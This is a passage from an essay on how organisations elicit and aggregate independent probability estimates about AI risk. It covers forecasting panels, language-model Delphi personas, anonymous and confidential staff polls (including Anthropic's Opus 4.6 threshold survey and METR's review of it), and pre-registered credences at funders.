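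The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. They expected the answer to even the best of these questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

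The groups were much closer when Rosenberg and his co-authors asked about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction or some other very bad outcome for humanity, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon such things could happen. Sceptics expected change to be slow, as it usually has been, and wanted strong evidence before predicting an exception. Concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people was reason enough to expect one.

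### LEAP

The Institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began publishing results in 2025. It regularly surveys several hundred experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP follows the same people over several years instead of repeating one questionnaire until the answers stop changing much. Since the Institute publishes results throughout the project, panelists can read what the others said before answering the next survey.

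*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a survey from that spring about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

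The two groups almost agree on this LEAP question, whereas they disagreed about extinction in 2022. But the question is about when AI will reach a certain level, and people can agree on that while disagreeing about the danger. Panelists also have to predict what the panel will one day accept, so their answers depend partly on how hard they think their colleagues are to convince. The Institute also wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the two groups may again have agreed on a forecast that is too slow.

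### Independent minds or two camps

The 169 participants argued for four months without converging, which is fair evidence against a cascade or strong conformity between the groups. It is little evidence of source independence, because people who refuse to copy their opponents may still have learned their views from the same few friends and essays.

The gap between the two groups suggests that the members of each share something that shapes their estimates. If participants' errors had been purely personal, estimates would have varied widely within each group, but the two medians would have been similar. Instead, the experts' median for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Different assumptions about how fast the world changes explain this better than different evidence does. Months of sharing evidence should have brought the groups closer, but hearing another fact about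 AI doesn't tell anyone which assumption to start from. The adversarial collaboration is weaker evidence that two camps exist, because the organizers picked people for their opposing views, but it is better evidence about why such people continue to disagree.

When a panel has two camps, its average depends heavily on whom the organizer invites. If everyone in the adversarial collaboration had ended at their own group's median, the average of all 22 estimates would have been about 10%. With 16 concerned people and 6 sceptics, it would have been 14.6%, without anyone learning anything new. Inviting hundreds more people in the same proportions would make the 14.6% look more precise without making it more accurate. An organizer can avoid this problem by reporting each camp's estimate separately, along with the assumption that divides them. Who is invited also matters for Saeri's panel, because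 specialists in AI risk are likely to come mostly from one side.

### Confidence in safety cases

Some researchers want to use Delphi to decide how far to trust a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case's main claim rests on smaller ones, such as "the model can't carry out this kind of cyberattack" and "our tests would have shown it if it could". In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a safety case about cyber misuse. They found it hard to put a number on their confidence, although trying can improve the argument. They proposed a Delphi in which language models rate the smallest claims in place of experts, so that others could inspect and repeat the process.

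Small shifts in these ratings matter because the main claim may need every smaller claim to be true. If there are five independent smaller claims, each 90% likely, the probability that all five are true is 59%. If feedback nudges each rating up to 95%, that probability rises to 77%. A company whose staff all rate the claims a little too generously could become much too confident, and anonymous answers wouldn't help, because the staff share a bias. Panelists from outside the company would be a better safeguard.

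### Replacing the panel with language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a panel of only language models. (This is Tobias Lorenz, not the Lorenz of the Zurich experiment.) They note that a three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. They wanted estimates that a risk analyst could get cheaply and update whenever the evidence changed.

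In their protocol, the analyst writes a question and a file of evidence. Five copies of one model each receive a different persona, such as a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy produces an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason without seeing the others' answers. Another copy, the facilitator, summarizes the numbers and the main arguments without attributing them. The five then revise their estimates, and the analyst takes the mean or median of the final ones.

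Lorenz and Fritz first checked the estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks, which are sets of hacking tasks with published success rates for various AI systems. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining rates and descriptions of the systems. For the two leading commercial models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean rate of the other systems.

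These results are impressive, but they don't test the Delphi, because the panels answered in a single round without feedback. The correlations show only that the average of five first estimates was accurate. The task was also easier than most questions about risk, because the panel could place the hidden system among others whose scores it had seen. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, part of the high correlation came from the panels telling easy kinds of task from hard ones. Within a single kind of task, the correlation was 0.71.

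The model panels were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The comparisons with human experts use the full procedure, with feedback and a second round, on questions whose right answers nobody knows. In one earlier study, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to develop malware successfully with the help of AI models of different abilities. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's, and Claude's were about 13 points from the same panel's. Agreement with human experts is a weak test when the experts disagree this much. Both models' median estimates of how much melting ice sheets would add to sea level by 2050 under high warming were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120.

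### Whether five personas are five judges

The personas are procedurally independent in the first round because none sees another's estimate. Lorenz and Fritz tested how much variety the personas add by comparing answers from different personas on one model with answers from the same persona on different models. They used questions about ransomware from another study of human experts.

| Comparison | Average difference before feedback | After feedback |
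| --- | --- | --- |
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Even before feedback, changing the model made twice as much difference as changing the persona. After feedback, personas on the same model almost entirely agreed. Human panelists on the same questions also moved closer together but kept about three quarters of their original spread. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecaster personas on the malware questions, the panel's average changed by only two to three points.

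The formula for shared error gives a rough estimate of how many independent judges such a panel is equivalent to. Suppose one persona's typical error is 5 points, close to the panels' average error on the benchmarks. If two personas typically differ by only 2.4 points, their errors have a correlation of about 0.88, and five of them are equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. This is only an illustration, because the 5-point and 2.4-point figures come from different tasks, but the true equivalent is probably much closer to one judge than to five.

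One of the ransomware questions shows how a shared error arises. It was meant to ask about the average ransom among victims who pay, which the evidence listed as $550,000, but the evidence also listed a 30% chance that a victim pays. In both models' panels, four of the five personas multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. The personas, which included a defensive specialist and a malware analyst, changed the model's claimed expertise more than its reasoning, so they read the evidence more alike than might be expected of different specialists.

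Using two models didn't help either, because both misread the same sheet. Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so agreement between models can also come from shared training data. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the personas' reasoning. When they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A human panel can make the same kind of mistake, but an organizer can rarely reconvene it the next day to ask a clearer question.

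Being able to rerun the panel is a better reason to use language models than the number of personas. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence, rephrase a question or switch models, and see which change alters the answer. Lorenz and Fritz advise treating the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models as better signs of uncertainty than the spread after feedback. On their ransomware questions, an analyst who looked only at one model's final answers would have seen five simulated experts within about half a point of one another.

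## Anonymous polls and staff surveys at AI safety organizations

An organization can poll its own staff about a risk in a day, without simulated experts or months of rounds. Whether the answers are honest and independent depends on who can trace them and on what staff had already heard when they answered. Managers often call such polls anonymous and assume that this ensures both.

### Anonymous, confidential and blind

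Nobody, including the organizer, can trace an anonymous answer to the person who gave it. If an answer is confidential, the organizer knows who gave it but keeps the name private. An answer is blind if the respondent gave it before seeing or hearing anyone else's, whether or not other people know who the respondent is.

A poll can be anonymous, confidential or blind without having the other two properties. If a team debates a research plan and then drops unsigned slips into a box, the votes are anonymous but not blind, because everyone has heard the others' opinions. If the members instead email their votes to an assistant who passes on only the totals, the votes are confidential but still not blind. If they write their votes on cards before the debate and hold them up together, the votes are blind, but everyone can see who wrote what.

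Online forms make it easy to confuse anonymous, confidential and blind responses. A form that people can open only with a work account is confidential at best, even if it is labeled anonymous. A live poll with a running total can be anonymous, but only the first vote is blind, because later voters can see the total before they answer.

An anonymous poll can reveal views that staff were hiding from the director, but it can't recover the original estimates of staff who changed their minds after hearing the director's number.

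### What anonymity changes

In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people who wrote down their answers privately after hearing the group's wrong ones went along with the group much less often than people who answered aloud. In Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 experiments, some students sat in separate cubicles and answered by pressing a button, so the others couldn't tell whose answer was whose. They made fewer errors than students who answered face to face, but the unanimous wrong answers still misled them some of the time. Anonymity reduced the social pressure, but the students could still infer that several other people were probably right.

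Confidentiality seems to offer weaker protection than anonymity. Anthony Ong and David Weiss reported in 2000 that students who had cheated on a task were far more likely to admit it on an anonymous questionnaire than on a confidential one. Giving an unpopular forecast is different from admitting to cheating, but an employee who thinks her company's new model is dangerous may have more to lose than a student, and in a confidential survey she has to trust the colleague who holds the list of names.

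A drawback of anonymity is that organizers can't easily follow up on unusual answers. If seven people put a risk at about 5% and one puts it at 60%, the organizer will want to know whether the eighth person has seen something the others missed or has misread the question, but she can't ask without knowing who it was. Asking everyone to write a reason beside their number helps, but the reason may raise a further question. The organizer can also have each respondent choose a random code, then post questions to the codes for respondents to answer without giving their names.

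Respondents aren't accountable for careless anonymous estimates, which was one of Sackman's complaints about Delphi. The organizer also can't check the estimates against each person's track record or give more weight to a member who has spent a year on the subject.

In a small team, a survey may also not be truly anonymous. Suppose six people give an average of 30%, then one leaves and the other five repeat their answers, which average 24%. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the person who left had said 60% (6 × 30 − 5 × 24). Breaking results down by job title can also reveal individual answers when only one or two people hold each job. Written comments are even riskier because colleagues recognize one another's favorite topics.

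A confidential survey avoids some of these problems because the organizer can ask respondents what they meant. How the organizer follows up can change the results, as it did in a survey at a leading AI company.

### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires it to take stronger precautions once a model reaches certain levels of ability. One of these levels, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A model that could do this might speed up AI development so much that safety work couldn't keep pace.

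Anthropic used to rely on automated tests to show that a model was well short of the threshold. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed most of them. In one test, it used an experimental setup to make a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. In the system card, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic therefore based its judgment primarily on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

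Staff judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, remember and act). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

Several of those five had given other answers that didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views and reports that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Elsewhere in the same document, it gives the result as 0 of 16.

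Checking a surprising answer is sensible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the original count, because outsiders could not have questioned the final count without it. Anthropic also describes the case for ruling out the threshold as more tenuous than for any earlier model. The verdict affected the company's precautions less than one might expect, because it had already promised to report on the risk of sabotage by the model whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

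The follow-up may not have been necessary. Anthropic had set no cut-off in advance, but it expected a model that met the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of the company's areas of work. Five out of sixteen might well have fallen short of that. The company could have published the original split, explained why it doubted some of the five, and reached the same decision. Instead, it changed the five to zero, which made a divided staff look unanimous.

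### Following up with one side

Following up only with people who gave a particular answer can bias a survey even if nobody pressures them. Suppose that, if all 16 staff understood the question and thought it over, 4 would say a model meets a threshold and 12 would say it doesn't. But a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer.

| | Say it meets the threshold | Say it doesn't |
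| --- | --- | --- |
| Considered views | 4 | 12 |
| First answers | 6 | 10 |
| After checking only those who said it does | 3 | 13 |
| After checking everyone | 4 | 12 |

The organizer talks to the six people who said yes, finds that three of them misread the question, and changes their answers to no. She has no reason to call the people who said no, so she misses one who misread the question and should have said yes. The final count of yes answers is therefore too low, even though each correction was right. The classical Delphi method has a similar flaw when only panelists with outlying answers have to defend them.

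How much this affected Anthropic's survey depends on which mistakes people made. Any of the eleven who answered "unlikely" while imagining an easier threshold than the real one would give the same answer to the real question. But people who imagined some other threshold, or who would have changed their minds on reflection, could have moved in either direction. Anthropic counted all five people it contacted on the same side, and nobody knows how many of the eleven would have changed their answers if they had received the same message.

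Anthropic could also have contacted a few of the eleven, chosen at random. Better still, it could have clarified the question and sent it to all sixteen again, which would have taken perhaps an hour of staff time in total.

### METR's review

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reviewed that argument over the following weeks. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, neither of which it had published.

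METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises the answer options as one of the main problems. The lowest option on the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that option, and Anthropic would have reported the same 0 of 16 as if they had all put it at 1%. A 40% chance of a dangerous capability within three months is not a very low risk. METR suggests adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. As in the urn game, people share much less of what they know when they choose a category than when they give a probability.

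The wording may also have pushed people towards "unlikely". Anthropic titled the form "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the level of precautions associated with the threshold, and told staff at the top of the form that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Respondents thus learned what the company expected before giving their own views, as a grant reviewer does when the programme officer mentions the sum she has in mind. METR rates this as a minor issue and thinks it reasonable for the company to tell people what a survey is for.

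METR also doubts that staff can judge such questions well, because its own experiments on programmers' productivity have made it sceptical of what people report about AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. This suggests that the impressions of Anthropic's staff could also be far off, though an error in that direction would lead them to overrate Opus 4.6 rather than underrate it. METR is especially doubtful that respondents can predict what better scaffolding could get out of a model they haven't used much.

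The reviewers treat the small sample as another minor weakness. Even if the sixteen had been chosen at random from the technical staff, and one in ten of that staff thought the model met the threshold, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance that the sample included none of them. A larger survey would better estimate the spread of opinion in the company, but it wouldn't remove errors that colleagues share because they use the same tools and hear the same internal news.

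METR's most serious complaint about how Anthropic presented the survey concerns one of the five people Anthropic contacted. Anthropic told METR that this respondent never directly answered the question as intended and "was clearly answering something different". But Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to write that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't directly answer.

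The reviewers noticed a smaller slip of the same kind. Staff had considered what the model could do with "modest" improvements to its scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest", which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR removed both points from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

METR's criticism of the follow-up is fairly mild. It thinks people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, but it had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It notes that it saw only summaries of the conversations. Someone can feel pressure that wouldn't show up in a summary, for example if she receives a message about her answer and learns that colleagues who answered "unlikely" didn't get one.

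METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this mostly on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed if it had needed to rely only on the evidence in the original Risk Report.

That outside evidence is more useful than a few extra survey responses would have been, because it doesn't depend on the impressions of Anthropic's staff. But much of it came from months of public use after the release, so it wasn't available when the company had to decide in February.

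The review was also not entirely independent. Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company removed nothing. METR hopes to end this veto power in future reviews.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already responded "Yikes" to Anthropic's reliance on an employee survey, though he added that other companies' systems were worse. In the second part of his commentary, he called the release correct but warned that the process behind it was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a later model. He and METR both accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 without much trust in the method. That is reasonable when a model is probably still below a threshold but a survey can't show by how much.

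### Before and after Opus 4.6

Anthropic had surveyed its staff about earlier models, but it gave the survey less prominence. In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the "Internal model use survey" comes last in the autonomy section, after the automated tests. It also comes last in the Opus 4.5 card. In the Opus 4.6 card it comes first, and Anthropic explains that most of the tests after it no longer help to rule out the threshold.

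Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, but for Opus 4.6 the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic reasonably points out that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model can't have a well-informed opinion of it. On average, the sixteen respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 152%, which was lower than in the earlier surveys. The drop more likely reflects the change in respondents than a less helpful model.

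That average also depends heavily on the high end of the range. Estimates ran from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. If all sixteen people gave an estimate and only one said 700%, the other fifteen averaged about 115%. Colleagues could probably also guess who gave the 700% estimate.

For later models, Anthropic could sometimes avoid the question by comparing them with a more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published three weeks after METR's review, concludes that the model doesn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. A weaker model should be safe to release if a stronger one was, but this argument depends on the evidence about the stronger model, and METR's review covered nothing more capable than Opus 4.6.

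Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to 15 July, also discusses automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to ask outsiders to review the report, but according to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so. METR found the miscounted response only because Anthropic had shared unpublished details, so a similar mistake could easily go unnoticed without a reviewer who has that kind of access.

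### Two earlier polls

Anthropic used its survey to help decide how to classify a model. Two earlier polls of people working on AI safety were meant only to show outsiders what a team thought.

In August 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their ratings of 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity. They rated each argument on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and added comments. In April 2023, the AI safety company Conjecture polled its employees on how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It received 23 responses and published the results the following month (Conjecture, 2023).

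| Poll | Who could trace an answer | What respondents had seen beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind alignment team, 2022 | Readers couldn't; the team hasn't said who inside it could | Yudkowsky's arguments, and possibly colleagues' views, since the team had discussed the arguments |
| Conjecture, 2023 | Not stated | A public forecast, for the question on timing |
| Anthropic, 2026 | The organizers | A title and wording that indicated what the company expected |

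None of the three organizations has publicly stated clearly whether respondents could see one another's answers, so readers can't tell how independent eight or sixteen similar answers are.

The DeepMind team hid who had said what by sorting the ratings for each argument from "agree" to "disagree", so that a column in the published table didn't correspond to a person. This also meant that readers couldn't see which opinions went together, such as whether the people who doubted that countries could cooperate also doubted that researchers could learn to read a model's internal workings.

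The comments revealed more about respondents' identities. Yudkowsky had argued that someone would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Objections to this framing appear in nearly the same words in comments on four arguments. A colleague who knew who disliked the phrase could probably have worked out who gave several of the ratings.

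On the other hand, people can give reasons anonymously, as they did in the comments. The comments showed that team members often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much danger it implied, which a count of answers alone would have hidden. The team concluded that it should have asked for two separate ratings. Also, some respondents had looked at Yudkowsky's original arguments and others at one- or two-sentence summaries.

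The lack of names made the ratings harder to question. When a reader challenged the team's disagreement with one argument, one member replied that they couldn't remember their own rating and would now rate the argument "unclear".

The team later shared a spreadsheet template for other groups, with one column for each person. Ratings stay blind only if everyone fills in a separate copy.

At Conjecture, employees' median estimate of the chance that people would lose control of AI, causing extinction or a similar disaster, was 70%. When the question also covered deliberate misuse, the median was 80%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question. Conjecture didn't specify a period, which several respondents complained about, so one person may have been thinking of this century and another of all future time. One employee's two answers seemed inconsistent, which Conjecture attributed to a probable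 misreading, but it didn't report checking.

Employees answered the question on timing using a page from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the public forecast was 2031. The most common answers among the 18 respondents were 2030 and 2035. Conjecture warns that the public forecast had probably anchored them. If so, it would explain part of their agreement, even if no employee saw a colleague's estimate.

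Hiring creates a similar dependence. One reader of Conjecture's results objected that they would have been much the same whatever the true level of danger, because an organization tends to attract people who share its founders' fears. Estimates from a broader group give this some support. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, many of them leaders in AI safety, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This figure and Conjecture's come from different years and different questions, and the 59 are only those who agreed to have their answers published. But the gap is large for two groups that both worry about AI, and making either poll more anonymous would not have narrowed it.

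## Recording credences before the discussion or the result

Pre-registered credences put each person's probability on record, with a date, before the discussion, the experiment's result or the grant's outcome. This makes it possible to check how a person's view later changed and how accurate it was, which an anonymous poll does not allow.

A credence recorded before a discussion is a blind first estimate if its author hasn't yet heard what colleagues think. Recording credences this way protects against cascades, conformity and anchoring, and lets the group see afterwards who moved towards whom.

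Recording a credence before an experiment's result guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that one expected it all along. A researcher who learns that a new training method has halved a model's false answers may sincerely remember having predicted it, but a note from March giving the method a 30% chance of working would show that she hadn't. Funders can guard against the same bias by recording credences before a grant's outcome is known, and they can also score these forecasts once enough grants have ended.

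Only a record made before the discussion protects independence. A team of eight could talk for a month, settle on 70% because the director said it first, and write that down the day before the result. The team can score the number and nobody can misremember it, but all eight credences may just reflect the director's opinion.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicts that AI systems will automate coding early in 2027 and surpass the best humans at every cognitive task within about a year. Readers can check these predictions against events because the publication date is on record, but the scenario doesn't record independent judgments. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in *50* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, that work began more than a year before publication and that he, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen discussed and worked on everything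 together to some extent. The timing roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when they started. It would therefore be a mistake to count the scenario as three independent forecasts of 2027.

### Two colleagues who leave at 55%

Suppose Ines and Tom are estimating the probability that a grantee will release a working tool by the end of next year. Ines privately records 20% and Tom records 60%. After meeting for an hour, both estimate 55%.

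A director who hears only the outcome of the meeting learns that Tom and Ines agree on 55%. If she also sees their first estimates, 60% for Tom and 20% for Ines, she knows that the average was 40% and that Ines moved 35 points while Tom moved 5. The consensus gives Tom's first estimate seven times the weight of Ines's (⅞ × 60 + ⅛ × 20 = 55).

That may be right, because Tom may have tried a prototype last week. But he may also just be more senior. The director can't tell which from the numbers, but now knows to ask Ines what changed her mind. If she mentions the prototype, the director can look at it. If she says Tom seemed very sure, the director may prefer to use 40%.

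Once the deadline passes, she can score all the estimates. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Estimate | Score if the tool appears | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ines before the meeting, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
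| Tom before the meeting, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of the two, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Both after the meeting, 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |

The consensus will prove more accurate than the average if the tool appears, and less accurate if it doesn't. But one outcome can't show whether meeting was a good idea, since the tool could easily appear even if 40% was the right probability. If 40% were right for every question of this kind, the director would need about 170 of them before the average's lead over the consensus reached twice its standard error. A small team can learn within months who defers to whom, but it may need many years to learn whether deferring makes its estimates more accurate.

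The Brier score also rewards honesty. If Ines believes 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 from writing 20% and about 0.28 from writing 55%, so moving her first estimate towards Tom's would worsen her expected score. Writing down her first estimate may make her reluctant to revise it, as with any blind estimate, though she wasn't in this example.

### Forecasts of research results

Many researchers preregister their studies by committing publicly to hypotheses and methods before they collect data. This makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but it doesn't record what other people in the field expected. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) propose also collecting those expectations. They point out that scientists often judge a result by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way of recording what anyone expected beforehand.

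Advance forecasts could be especially useful for null results, which journals are reluctant to publish. Suppose ten colleagues predict, on average, that a training method will cut a model's false answers by 12 percentage points, and the experiment finds a cut of 1 point, give or take 3. Without the forecasts, this would look like an uninteresting finding of no clear effect, but with them, readers can see that it contradicts what the colleagues expected.

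Forecasts can also improve a study before it starts. In *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt suggests asking people which outcomes they can predict easily, so that researchers who can include only a few questions can measure the uncertain outcomes. On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which grew out of this work, researchers post surveys that take forecasters 5 to 15 minutes. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, researchers can look at the forecasts before running the study or after they have the results. A team that looks early may design a better study, but it will know what its colleagues expect when it analyses the data.

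Seniority is a poor guide to whose forecasts to trust. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) compared experts' and non-experts' forecasts of how various incentives would change people's effort on a task. Experts with more citations, higher rank or more relevant experience were no more accurate than other experts. As a group, the experts did better than the non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. DellaVigna and Pope also used measures such as effort and earlier accuracy to identify non-experts who then outperformed the experts. An AI safety team that wants forecasts of its next experiment therefore has little reason to ask only its senior staff.

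More evidence should come from the study described in DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results*, which covers all 100 projects posted on the platform between 2020 and 2024. It includes over 53,000 forecasts and has results for 66 projects so far. DellaVigna and Vivalt also invited people to forecast the study's own findings.

### Forecasts attached to grants

In early 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research now called Coefficient Giving, began experimenting with numerical forecasts about its decisions, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. It hoped to state explicitly the predictions implicit in its grantmaking and check them later.

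*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) explains how this worked across all the funder's causes. The investigator recommending a grant could add predictions to an optional part of the internal write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by a certain date. After the grant was approved, the predictions went into a database. The same investigator usually marked them true or false later, often while considering whether to renew the grant.

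By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and investigators had marked 743 as true or false. The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The clearest exception was predictions above 90%, of which only slightly more than half came true. There were eight of those, but even three failures in eight would have a probability under 1% if each prediction had a 95% chance of coming true.

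A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that forecasts near both ends of the scale looked a little too extreme. Prieto checked and agreed that this was evidence of broader overconfidence, though he found the size of the effect uncertain.

The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Slides from Open Philanthropy split it into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

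Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. It was 0.004, which has a square root of about 0.06, so the probabilities were typically off by about 6 percentage points. Resolution measures how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between how often events happened at each stated probability and how often they happened overall. Events happened about half the time overall, so the largest possible gap was about 50 points, and the typical gap was 19. The last part, uncertainty, depends only on how often events happened overall.

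Investigators thus judged their own uncertainty well but were much worse at predicting which grants would meet their goals. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, suspects that better resolution requires researching each question, whereas investigators made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. For comparison, untrained forecasters in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, but they answered different questions and could update their forecasts.

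These results are weaker because investigators chose and scored their own questions. They might have picked easy ones, or given themselves the benefit of the doubt when an outcome was ambiguous. The 743 scored predictions also aren't a random sample, since many overdue predictions were waiting for a renewal decision. Only 2% of predictions were about bad outcomes, too few to test whether investigators were optimistic about their grants.

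When a reader suggested having a colleague choose the questions, Prieto replied that Open Philanthropy was trying something similar. He expected this approach to be hard to expand, because outsiders lack context, investigators lack time to supply it, and most of the information is confidential.

These forecasts do little to protect independence. Investigators made them partly to communicate more clearly with decision-makers, who might otherwise read "seems likely" as anything from 55% to 90%. But a decision-maker who sees the investigator's 70% before forming her own estimate may anchor on it. Prieto describes no separate forecasts by colleagues and doesn't say whether investigators discussed the grants with colleagues before forecasting. A funder could easily get a separate forecast by sending a second person the write-up with the probabilities removed and asking her to fill them in.

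GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, has a similar practice. It made 660 grant forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 already had results when it gathered them. It considered its score reasonable but concluded that its forecasting still needed a lot of work.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its credences about AI and offered to pay anyone whose arguments changed them. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap systems able to do any human job would.

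| Proposition | Published credence | Credence that would earn $500,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing control of AGI causes extinction or a similar disaster, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The Fund offered $1.5 million for moving either of the top two figures below 3% or above 75%. Because it had published its starting credences first, it couldn't later claim to have agreed with a critic all along.

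The credences were Nick Beckstead's own and didn't necessarily represent his team's, according to a footnote, although they looked like the Fund's position. The Fund would decide for itself whether an essay had changed its mind. It planned to have a panel of superforecasters review some of the entries and recommend further prizes, to reassure entrants who doubted that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake.

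Entrants had seen the Fund's numbers before they wrote, so their estimates weren't blind, and they had a financial reason to disagree. The Fund accepted this because it was looking for arguments that would change its decisions. It never found out how well the prizes worked. FTX went bankrupt that November, the team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest with $225,000 in prizes, judged by a panel of its employees. The panelists' credences ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy kept the panelists' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to one person's beliefs.

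A range shows entrants that the judges disagree, which a single figure would hide. But it doesn't show where most judges' estimates fall, or whether those who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried about it. It also records change poorly, because every judge in the middle could move by ten points without altering either end.

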